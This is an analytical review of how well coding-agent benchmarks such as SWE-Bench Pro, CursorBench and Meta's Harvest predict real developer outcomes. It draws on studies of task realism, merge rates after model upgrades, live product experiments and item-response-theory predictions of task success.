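In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. They took the first message of each session and kept the 718 that developers had written themselves and that asked for a programming task. GPT-5.4 then sorted the contents of each request by type of information. In a bug report, for example, these types can include the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the problem and the software environment.

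In 88% of the real requests, developers stated little more than the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with incidental details such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. The difference in length is smaller, with real requests averaging 1,427 characters and four common benchmarks averaging between 1,672 and 2,776. Some developers paste in long logs or code, which probably raises the average for real requests.

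Developers also ask for kinds of work that these benchmarks leave out. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analyzes 4,782 sessions from the programming tools of JetBrains, where its authors work. A language model sorted about 14,000 user messages into 16 types. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%, but together they make up 93.8% of SWE-Bench Pro. In the other messages, developers asked the agent to explain code, plan a change, review or refactor existing work, or run a command.

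A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in these the developers often switched between types of work. For example, a developer might ask for a feature, then ask how the existing code behaves, and later request a review. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three language models agreed on only 76.1% of the labels and the team has no human labels to check them against.

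The mix of requests also depends on whose sessions researchers study. Slinko and colleagues applied the same method to three public collections, including SWE-chat, and found a visibly different mix in each. They conclude that no single benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark makers should say which users their benchmark represents.

### The same tasks with less information

To test whether sparse requests change the ranking, Kim and colleagues rewrote the requests for 381 tasks from the two benchmarks in several forms, keeping the codebase, the human fix and the hidden tests the same. They used GPT-5.4 to separate each description into its types of information and rephrase it in the casual style of SWE-chat. For the main comparison, they chose one form of each task so that the mix matched real requests. About three quarters of the tasks state only the problem or feature,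 and the rest add some incidental detail.

They ran seven models three times each in the scaffold mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Original descriptions (place) | Realistic requests (place) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% (1) | 45.9% (1) |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% (2) | 43.5% (3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% (3) | 41.6% (4) |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% (4) | 44.0% (2) |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% (5) | 40.7% (5) |
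| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% (6) | 36.7% (6) |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% (7) | 30.1% (7) |

Every model did worse with realistic requests, by 6.4 points on average, or about 14% of its original score. The order changed much less. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, and the two models it passed dropped one place each. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 36/336, or about 0.89.

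Kim and colleagues have only weak evidence that the ranking changes, though they stress this finding. The models in second to fifth place started within 1.7 points of each other, and MiMo V2.5 Pro's new lead over Qwen3.7 Plus is half a point, less than the variation between runs. The researchers report a significant shift of 3.7 points in the gap between the two models, but the scores in their table imply a shift of 1.5. They also point out that MiMo V2.5 Pro costs 6.5 cents per task and Qwen3.7 Plus 16.1 cents, so buyers who followed the original ranking would have chosen the more expensive model. However, buyers who treated a one-point gap as a tie would have chosen the cheaper model anyway.

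The information in a request mattered more than the choice between several of these models. The researchers gave four of them bug reports, removing one more type of information each time. Leaving out the reproduction steps, the environment and the incidental details lowered the success rate by only 1.8 points in total. Leaving out the desired behaviour as well lowered it by another 8.0 points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place in the table, and the loss was significant for all four models. For feature requests, leaving out the reason for the feature lowered the success rate by 3.4 points on average, though the loss was significant for only one model. A casual tone made no consistent difference.

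Only about 5% of real requests included the desired behaviour or the reason for a feature. A developer reporting a bug may therefore benefit more from adding a sentence about what the program should do instead than from switching to a slightly higher-ranked model.

The 6.4-point fall may overstate how much less useful the agents become. A sparse request often allows several reasonable solutions, but the hidden tests check for the original solution. A developer might accept a different one or correct it in the next message. The study also didn't include any of the leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, so it can't show whether the models at the top of a leaderboard would keep their order.

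Developers in real sessions also reveal what they want in stages. To test the effect of this, Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains split the descriptions of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into up to three successive messages without leaving out any requirement. Across four models, this roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently raise or lower the resolve rate. Together with the results from Kim and colleagues, this suggests that missing information harms agents' performance more than receiving information in stages does. But Slinko's team wrote all the messages in advance, so they couldn't respond to what the agent had done, and the team ran no significance tests.

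### Turning a developer's session into a tested task

Rewritten tasks still come from open-source issues. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe how Meta builds a benchmark, Harvest, from requests that its own developers typed into a coding assistant. REAP is the automatic process that selects the tasks:

1. It finds a merged change that contains code from exactly one conversation with the assistant, and keeps the developer's request word for word.
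2. It removes that change from the current codebase. Going back to the old version of the code wouldn't work, because many of Meta's development tools support only recent versions.
3. A language model discards requests that tests can't judge, such as changes to documentation. Other filters discard automatic messages and requests that name the merged change, which the agent could simply look up.
4. Meta's build system proposes tests that the change might affect, and an agent discards the unrelated ones.
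5. The process runs the remaining tests three times on the code without the change. It keeps a test only if the third run fails, because the first runs often fail for reasons unrelated to the code.

The last two steps correct a fault in an earlier version, which ran every proposed test once before checking whether it was relevant. Some tests failed that run because of a timeout or a crash in the test system, then passed later even if the agent had changed nothing, which inflated solve rates.

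The process reduced tens of thousands of merged changes to 132 tasks. Hack, a language Meta developed, accounts for the largest share, followed by Python, C++ and Kotlin. Refactoring and new features are the most common types of work, but no type makes up more than a quarter of the tasks. The median change is 39 lines across two files. In one request, a developer reports that a search filter is broken and points to a file that shows how it should work. Many requests use Meta's internal vocabulary without explaining it.

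### Harvest beside the public rankings

Jha and colleagues ran five models on Harvest three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 58.2%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a point of it. The researchers treat these three as tied, because one point is only one or two of the 132 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind, and the lowest score was 42.9%.

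SWE-bench Verified puts these models in the same groups as Harvest. On Vals AI's leaderboard, the top three are within 0.6 points of each other and Sonnet 4.5 is about 8 points behind. But the leaders score much higher on SWE-bench Verified than on Harvest, at around 78% versus 58%.

SWE-Bench Pro would have been a worse guide to the top group. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on Scale AI's public tasks, but that lead disappears at Meta, as it did on Scale AI's private start-up code.

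Meta also used Harvest to compare two scaffolds. The one with about three times as many tools consistently solved more tasks. Giving the simpler scaffold a few pages of notes about the codebase's conventions raised its solve rate by 6.4 points but made runs about 32% slower. The same notes didn't help the scaffold with more tools and could slightly lower its results. In the simpler scaffold only, the notes made more difference than the choice among the three leading models.

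Harvest covers a part of Meta's work that favours agents. Every task began as a request that an agent had helped turn into a merged change, so the benchmark excludes requests that the original agent failed to complete. It also leaves out conversations with more than one request, documentation changes and changes that affect only the user interface. Jha and colleagues expect its tasks to be clearer than production requests in general. They also warn that one of the agents' tools might reveal the removed code. The code is private, so nobody outside Meta can check how often that happens.

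### Work that spreads over several messages

In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built tasks from longer exchanges. Their benchmark, CropChat, has 242 tasks from 61 of the public codebases in SWE-chat. A language model combines the requirements from all the conversations that contributed to a piece of work into one specification, which averages 374 words. CropChat therefore keeps what developers wanted but not how they asked for it. The first message is usually a poor guide to the work, since 87.6% of the specifications across CropChat and a smaller set of private company tasks rely on something the developer said later.

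The researchers tested four models in three scaffolds. Kimi K3 led in every scaffold, scoring between 30.9% and 39.3%, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.2 scored between 21.1% and 26.4%. Kimi K3 also leads GLM-5.2 by 10.6 points on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, so these two models rank in the same order in both evaluations.

The order of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra is much less certain. A language model wrote CropChat's tests, and the researchers checked them on 30 tasks whose first set of tests had needed revision. Even after revision, the tests rejected 34% of the Terra solutions that GPT-6 Astra judged correct, and 49% of those from GPT-5.5. These tasks were probably harder to test than the rest. But the two models are never more than two points apart in the same scaffold, so even a much smaller difference in wrongful rejections could decide which ranks higher.

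### CursorBench

Cursor sells a code editor that lets developers choose between models from several companies. *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's article about Cursor as a customer, reports that Cursor's evaluation team noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models, and built CursorBench in response. One CursorBench task consists of an error trace and the word "fix".

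CursorBench's tasks come from real Cursor sessions. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that Cursor finds them with a tool that traces finished code back to the request that produced it. According to Epoch AI, the tasks include bug finding, planning, code review and understanding a codebase. This range makes CursorBench more similar to the JetBrains sessions than SWE-Bench Pro is.

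The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), in which Cursor presents one of its own models, lists ten models' scores on CursorBench and two public benchmarks. The CursorBench ranking has a rank correlation of 0.87 with SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends SWE-bench to other programming languages, and 0.88 with Terminal-Bench. In March 2026, the public rankings were therefore a good guide to the order on CursorBench. Where the report gives two scores for a model, these correlations use the one from Cursor's own tests, except for the Claude models on Terminal-Bench, where Cursor substituted the official leaderboard's scores in Claude Code.

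SWE-bench Multilingual scores poorly predicted the size of the gaps between models on CursorBench. Composer 2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7% and 73.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, but Composer 2 led by 12.9 points on CursorBench. Cursor has a commercial interest in that result. It trained Composer 2 with tools like those in its own editor and used CursorBench to guide the training. The model ranked second on CursorBench and fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual. Without Cursor's three models, the correlation between the two benchmarks rises to 0.93.

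The next model, Composer 2.5, showed a similar advantage. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it came third on several independent benchmarks but moved ahead on CursorBench when every model used its default settings. But Cursor has since reported that Composer 2.5 scored 27.7% on CursorBench 4.0, which adds longer tasks, and placed 73rd among 81 combinations of model and effort setting.

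Four models on the November 2026 leaderboard for CursorBench 4.0 also appear in the table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. The CursorBench scores below are for each model's highest effort setting.

| Model | CursorBench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.8% (1) | 55.8% (1) | 50.9% (2) | 67.4% (4) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.6% (2) | 52.6% (2) | 53.4% (1) | 73.7% (2) |
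| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% (3) | 37.3% (3) | 47.5% (3) | 72.7% (3) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.6% (4) | 19.1% (4) | 43.6% (4) | 73.8% (1) |

The order of the models on CursorBench is the same as on Terminal-Bench and close to the order on FrontierCode (ρ = 0.8), but it is nearly the reverse of the order on DeepSWE (ρ = −0.8). Four models are a very small sample, and two unrelated rankings of four would be identical one time in 24. Still, a Cursor user who relied on DeepSWE would have picked Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came last of the four on tasks from Cursor's own users.

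The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.8% at its lowest setting and 55.5% at its highest, which was above Fable 5.1's score at any setting. A slightly higher score can also cost much more. Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard with 57.8% at an average of $13.43 per task, but its third-highest setting scored 56.0% for $3.97. Cursor warns that small differences in score may not be meaningful.

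### Scores and behaviour in live products

A task taken from a real session still needs a grader, and the grading criteria may differ from the developer's. Cursor therefore also runs live experiments, in which different users get different versions of the product. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two ways the company judges the results. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that is still in the codebase after a set time. The other uses a language model to read the developer's next message. Moving on to another feature counts as a good sign, and pasting in an error message counts as a bad one.

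Heule and Katz write that even the best benchmarks only approximate real use, which is why Cursor also runs live tests. They don't report how well CursorBench scores predict the results of those tests.

In *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, O'Keefe and Volkov report what Cursor learned about individual models from hundreds of thousands of live requests. No model was best at everything. Fable was strongest at debugging and visual work, Opus at database queries and making code faster, and Sol at planning and understanding a codebase. Grok was good value for routine jobs. The article gives no scores for these types of work, but if the differences are real, a team's best model depends on its mix of work, and no single ranking can be right for every team. Cursor has an interest in this conclusion too, because it sells a service that picks a model for each request.

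Live success rates can also look much higher than benchmark scores. Cursor built a system that predicts how likely a developer is to be satisfied with the response to a request. Developers reacted well to the responses for 96% of the requests it rated most likely to succeed and 71% of those it rated least likely. Even the lower figure is above every score on CursorBench 4.0. Many live requests are simple, such as saving a change, and a developer who moves on may not have noticed a mistake.

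Microsoft has published a more direct comparison of benchmark scores and live results, though for a different kind of tool. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of a model that suggests a developer's next edit while they type. The team tested 20 candidate versions in full live experiments, in two phases, and compared the results with the candidates' scores on five internal benchmarks. The table shows some of the rank correlations, each based on only eight to ten experiments.

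| Benchmark measure | Live outcome | ρ, phase 1 | ρ, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on simulated editing sessions | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Score on simulated editing sessions | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at completing several lines | Characters kept after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Predicted ratio of acceptances to rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
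| Predicted ratio of acceptances to rejections | Characters kept after 5 minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |

None of these correlations is significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The second row is still a warning, because candidates with higher scores tended to have more of their suggestions dismissed. They also tended to show more suggestions, so the benchmark may partly have rewarded models for making suggestions more often. The predicted ratio was a better guide to dismissals but a poor guide to how much code developers kept.

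The model that Microsoft eventually released was 82.3% accurate at completing several lines, up from 75.9% for the previous model, but in a live test developers dismissed 12.2% more suggestions and kept 11.6% fewer characters after five minutes. The two comparisons aren't quite the same, because in the live test the previous model worked alongside a separate model for completing code. Changes to the editor also had a large effect. With the same model, hiding suggestions that the developer had already ignored cut dismissals by 22.4%.

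These correlations can't be applied directly to coding agents. An inline model has to predict what the developer wants and when to suggest nothing, whereas an agent receives an explicit request and can run tests before it answers. The candidates were also versions of the same model, and benchmarks predict differences between versions less well than differences between unrelated models.

The choice of outcome matters for agents too. One agent may need fewer corrections while another writes more code that lasts, and a benchmark could predict one of these outcomes without predicting the other. If Cursor published each model's Keep Rate alongside its CursorBench score, researchers could run a test like Microsoft's for agents.

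## Do developers finish more work with a higher-scoring model?

It is hard to compare how much work developers finish with two different models, because people who try a new model early may be more skilled than those who wait, and people who have both may save the stronger one for harder tasks. A US export control directive removed much of this problem in June 2026. It cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and the suspension lasted 19 days. Most of the developers who had adopted Fable 5 switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, 10.8 points lower than Fable 5.

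Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated the suspension as a natural experiment. The developers and their projects stayed the same, while a government decision, rather than the developers' own choice, changed which model they used.

### Comparing the change in two groups

A simple comparison of Fable 5 users' results with and without the model could mislead, because a holiday or an outage might have affected everyone in the same weeks. Hua therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same dates. In an invented example:

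| | Fable 5 suspended | Fable 5 available | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users' merge rate | 90% | 94% | +4 points |
| Other developers' merge rate | 91% | 93% | +2 points |

The other developers improved by 2 points without changing models, so the estimated effect of Fable 5 is 4 − 2 = 2 points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount if the model had made no difference.

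Claude Code can add a line to a pull request that names the model. Hua searched public GitHub for these lines and found 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days. The comparison group consists of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. The main outcome is the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua fitted this model:

Y = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + error

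Y is 1 if a pull request that developer i opened on day t was merged in time, and 0 otherwise. αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between developers, and γₜ accounts for anything that affected everyone on the same day. P0, P1 and P3 mark pull requests that Fable 5 users opened before the release, during the first three days, and after access returned, respectively. The suspension is the baseline, so β₁ and β₃ measure how much better these developers did with access to Fable 5. The main estimate is the average of β₁ and β₃.

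### What happened to merged work

Fable 5 users named the model in 82% of their pull requests before the suspension and in under 1% during it, but their merge rate hardly changed. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). The coefficient β₀ is a check that compares two periods without Fable 5, so it should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which isn't significantly different from zero but is larger in magnitude than Hua's 1.4-point estimate.

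Hua also compared the merge rates of 1,208 developers in the week before and the week after they switched models at one of five ordinary upgrades.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro, points | Change in merge rate, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
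| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| Weighted average | | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

Larger benchmark gains tended to go with larger falls in the merge rate (ρ = −0.9), but this is poor evidence that better models lower it. Every interval includes zero, and the five changes don't differ significantly from one another. Claude Code also had a quality problem in the days after Opus 4.7 came out. Two upgrades, Opus 4.7 to 4.8 and Opus 4.8 to 5, carry about 85% of the weight in the average because their estimates are the most precise.

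Developers who switched could have produced more pull requests even if the share they merged stayed the same. Across these five upgrades and an earlier one, they merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than developers who didn't switch. The interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%, so the effect could be a small loss or a useful gain.

### How large a gain could the study have missed?

Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so the merge rate could rise by at most 7.3 points. An increase of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, would be more than half of that maximum.

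The benchmark scores suggest roughly how large an effect to expect. Opus 4.8 fails 30.8% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks and Fable 5 fails 20.0%, so the stronger model removes about 35% of the failures. If it also removed 35% of the unmerged pull requests, the merge rate would rise by about 2.6 points. But developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything, even when they had access. The share of pull requests that named it averaged 54 points higher in the two periods with access than during the suspension. This lowers the expected increase to about 1.4 points, the same as Hua measured. The suspension result is therefore as compatible with a benefit proportional to the benchmark improvement as with no benefit.

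The upgrades are a stronger test. With upgrades weighted as in Hua's average, the new models failed about 28% fewer tasks on SWE-Bench Pro than their predecessors. Developers who switched had left 5% of their pull requests unmerged the week before, so a proportional benefit would have raised their merge rate by about 1.4 points. The interval for the actual change ends below that, at +0.2 points, or at +0.9 after subtracting the change among developers who didn't switch. But if every developer counts equally, regardless of how many pull requests they opened, the interval runs from −2.5 to +2.5 and no longer excludes a proportional benefit. Some pull requests also stay unmerged because the developer dropped the idea, which no model can prevent.

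Projects often run tests and other automated checks on each pull request. These left more room for improvement than the merge rate did, because 19% of the pull requests with checks failed at least one. A 28% reduction would have lowered this failure rate by about 5 points, but it changed by +0.3 points after the upgrades (−1.4 to +2.0). This is better evidence than the merge rate against a large improvement, although a check can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

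All these figures come from pull requests that name the model in their description, which make up only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests. Hua found that these pull requests had similar merge rates to other Claude Code pull requests, and repeated the suspension analysis on all pull requests opened by the same developers, whether or not they named a model. The estimate was +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But pull requests naming Fable 5 made up only 14% of that larger sample in the first three days and 2% after access returned, so even a sizeable benefit would be hard to detect.

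The return of Fable 5 was also a weak test. Only 27% of the pull requests in the main sample named it in the two weeks that followed. Subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and some may have saved it for particular tasks. Most of the difference in use therefore comes from the first three days.

### What a merge records

A merge in these data mostly shows that the developer who asked for the change was satisfied with it, and rarely that a maintainer approved someone else's work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who opened the request also merged it 95% of the time, and 90% of the requests had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. Stricter reviewers might have noticed a difference between models, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the changes that passed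 the tests.

Merging also doesn't measure time or difficulty. A developer who finishes a change in twenty minutes instead of an hour still has one merged pull request, and so does a developer who takes on a harder problem. Hua looked for signs that people gave Fable 5 bigger jobs. For the same developer, pull requests naming Fable 5 changed 16% more lines than others, but the interval, −9% to +48%, includes zero. After the five upgrades, developers mentioned about as many files as before and described their changes at similar length.

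Counts of merged pull requests can still detect large effects. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. The engineers merged an estimated 24% more pull requests than they would have without these tools (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). They already had AI assistance in their code editors, so this is the effect of adding a command-line agent. An effect that large from a model upgrade would have been well outside Hua's interval for weekly merges.

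### Ranking agents by merge rate

Merge rates for public pull requests depend on both the quality of the models and the habits of the people who use them. Hua collected pull requests naming Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 on seven Wednesdays in July and August. Developers merged 91.7% of those naming Opus 4.8, the model with the lower benchmark score, and 89.2% of those naming Fable 5, a significant difference. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, Opus 4.8's lead shrank to 0.9 percentage points and was no longer significant.

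The type of task can distort the ranking in the same way. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 closed pull requests from five agents. It included only those that someone other than their author had commented on or reviewed, which may help explain why its merge rates are much lower than Hua's.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merged, bug fixes only |
|---|---|---|---|
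| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% | 83.0% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% | 80.4% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% | – |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% | 45.6% |

Projects merged 82.1% of the documentation changes and 66.1% of the new features. If two equally good agents matched these average rates, but one did 80% documentation and 20% new features while the other did the reverse, the first would have a merge rate of 78.9% and the second 69.3%. The real agents' workloads also differed. New features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 29.2% of Copilot's.

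Pinna and colleagues therefore compared agents within each type of task. Only 6 of the 64 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing, and five of those were on bug fixes. The agents' ranking also varied by task type. Devin had the lowest merge rate overall, but it beat Codex on changes to tests, 64.7% to 59.6%. These comparisons still don't account for differences between users or repositories, and some projects may accept almost everything submitted.

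Even the overall rates depend on which pull requests researchers count. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) compares the same five agents and reports a 45% merge rate for Copilot, the lowest of the five. Codex has the highest merge rate in both studies.

A company's own records have similar problems. In the Microsoft study, engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks without it, compared with 11.4% more for Claude Code, although Claude Code had the better reputation at the time. The study compared each engineer's weeks with and without a tool, which removes lasting differences in skill. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI may have fitted Microsoft's way of working better. The study also compared products rather than models. Copilot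 can run Anthropic's models, and the researchers used it mainly with Claude Opus.

### Why a stronger model might add little

Hua's main explanation is that developers give agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a newer model's ability to solve more of the hard problems in SWE-Bench Pro would rarely matter. The high merge rates before each upgrade fit this explanation, as does a survey Hua cites of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic. Respondents mostly gave Claude low-stakes work that was easy to check, and more than half said they could fully hand off at most 20% of their work.

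Hua didn't test this explanation directly. If it fully explained the result, developers whose older model had left some work unmerged should have benefited more from an upgrade. Their merge rate changed by −1.3 points relative to developers who didn't switch, but the interval from −6.9 to +4.3 is too wide to show whether they benefited. The unchanged rate of failed checks fits the explanation less well, because those failures left the new models room to improve. Hua also points to work that the benchmark leaves out, such as interpreting the vague requests that real developers often write or revising a change after review.

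Developers who have learned what an agent can't do may also need weeks to discover that its successor can do it. Hua's upgrade analysis ends after one week, so it would miss any gain from developers gradually delegating harder work.

Human work after the code is written can also limit the benefit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they took up three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, developers made 180% more commits but published only 30% more releases. The effects grew around the launch dates of major models, so better models probably contributed, but much of the extra code didn't lead to more finished software.

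In their explanation, each stage of production combines output from the previous stage with human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For an invented stage that gives both inputs equal weight, this means

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code that arrives, H is the human effort and Y is the output, all equal to 1 at the start. If H stays the same, doubling X raises Y by 21%. Doubling X again adds only about 4 percentage points more, and no amount of code can raise Y by more than 26%. A first coding agent could therefore make a visible difference while a better one adds little, unless its code also needs less checking.

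### Experiments in which better models helped

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of people choosing their own model. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could, either with no AI or with one of seven models, from the small CodeLlama-7b to GPT-4o. Programmers with higher-scoring models generally finished tasks faster, though the gains in speed weren't proportional to the gaps in benchmark scores. How often programmers accepted a model's suggestions was a poor predictor of how well they performed. The models' scores were much further apart than those of today's leading models, and 80% of the participants were students.

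*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a larger experiment outside programming. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, either with one of 13 models or without AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%. For tasks that required several steps with other software, which are the closest to what a coding agent does, the reduction was 4.8% and not statistically significant. However, participants had only a chat window, so the models couldn't operate the software themselves.

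This result is compatible with the lack of improvement on GitHub, although Hua contrasts the two. Someone who needs 8% less time per task can finish 8.7% more tasks in the same hours, an increase within Hua's interval for weekly merges. The five upgrades in Hua's main analysis also came only six weeks to three months after the previous model. If time per task falls 8% a year, two months of progress would lead to about 1.4% more finished tasks, far too small an increase to detect in Hua's data.

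Merali's experiment also suggests that people can fail to benefit from a model's improvement. On analytical tasks, experts graded the answers the strongest models produced alone above 6 out of 7. Participants working with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. They improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse. If programmers do the same, a benchmark of agents working alone will overstate how much a better model improves the final result.

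Two companies have run randomised experiments on their own developers or customers, with different results. In Microsoft's live test of a new model for GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, users kept fewer characters of suggested code than with the two models it replaced. When Microsoft also made four changes to the editor, the loss shrank to 2.4% and was no longer statistically significant, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. Of 25 users of the new system who answered a survey, 22 noticed no difference in quality.

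Google found a clear benefit. Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, compared the standard Gemini with a version trained further on Google's internal code, documentation and code reviews. In September 2025 they randomly assigned 29,000 developers to one of the two for seven working days, mostly for use in a coding agent, without telling them which they had. On SWE-bench Verified, the customised model's score was only 1.05 times the standard model's. The differences at work were larger:

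| Measure | Customised model compared with standard Gemini |
|---|---|
| Submitted changes that used the agent | 11–14% more |
| Share of accepted code that survived into the final submission | 16.8% higher |
| Rounds of conversation needed | 23.1% fewer |

The first row omits some submitted changes, so part of the increase could be work that developers would otherwise have done without the agent. The blinding was also imperfect, as some developers with standard Gemini complained that quality had dropped and looked for ways to get the customised model back. Still, random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of merge rates. The standard model needed many more attempts to get Google's internal build rules and imports right, a weakness that SWE-bench Verified couldn't reveal because all its tasks come from public Python projects.

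## What predicts success on a given codebase better than a leaderboard position?

Google's internal build rules are one example of how a codebase can affect which model does best. Public projects also differ widely in how agents' work fares. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, analysed pull requests that five agents had opened in about 400 repositories. Differences between repositories made up about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests took to be merged or closed, even after Russo controlled for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the project's popularity and language. For rejections, the share was about a quarter. Some of this variation reflects reviewers' habits rather than the code, but an average over many projects is still a rough guide to any one of them.

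A team that wants a more specific prediction than a leaderboard rank can estimate an agent's success from the features of each task or test the candidate models on the team's own past work.

### Predicting success task by task

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty. In its simplest form, the chance that an agent of ability θ solves a task of difficulty β is

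P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent's chance of solving a task is 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty. In an invented example, agent A has an ability of 1.5 and agent B has an ability of 1.0.

| Task | Difficulty | A succeeds | B succeeds | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Medium | 1 | 62% | 50% | 12 |
| Hard | 3 | 18% | 12% | 6 |

A's lead in ability is the same throughout, but it makes three times as much difference on the medium task as on the easy one. A team that mostly delegates easy work would notice little benefit from the better agent, which fits Hua's explanation of the flat merge rates on GitHub.

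Stanford AIMS Lab fitted this formula to 80% of 134 agents' results on SWE-bench Verified and predicted the other 20% with an AUC of 0.941. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the formula needs earlier results for both the agent and the task, and there are no earlier results for a team's next request.

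Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to remove this limit. They split an agent's ability into one number for the model and one for the scaffold:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β))

This gives a prediction for an untested pairing of model and scaffold, provided that each has results in other pairings. A regression estimated each task's difficulty from ratings by two models. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the task's description, tests and reference solution on scales such as the complexity of the fix and the specialist knowledge it needs, and GPT-5.4 explored the codebase and rated it. The main experiments used 15 of the 28 ratings, and ten of those 15 were about the description. One version of the regression also used a numerical summary of the task's text from another language model.

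The table shows the AUC of the best version in each test. The simple guess uses only average success rates, and the upper limit comes from a formula fitted to all the results, including those it had to predict.

| What the method had not seen | Simple guess | Best version | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
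| Model–scaffold pairs, SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Model–scaffold pairs, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
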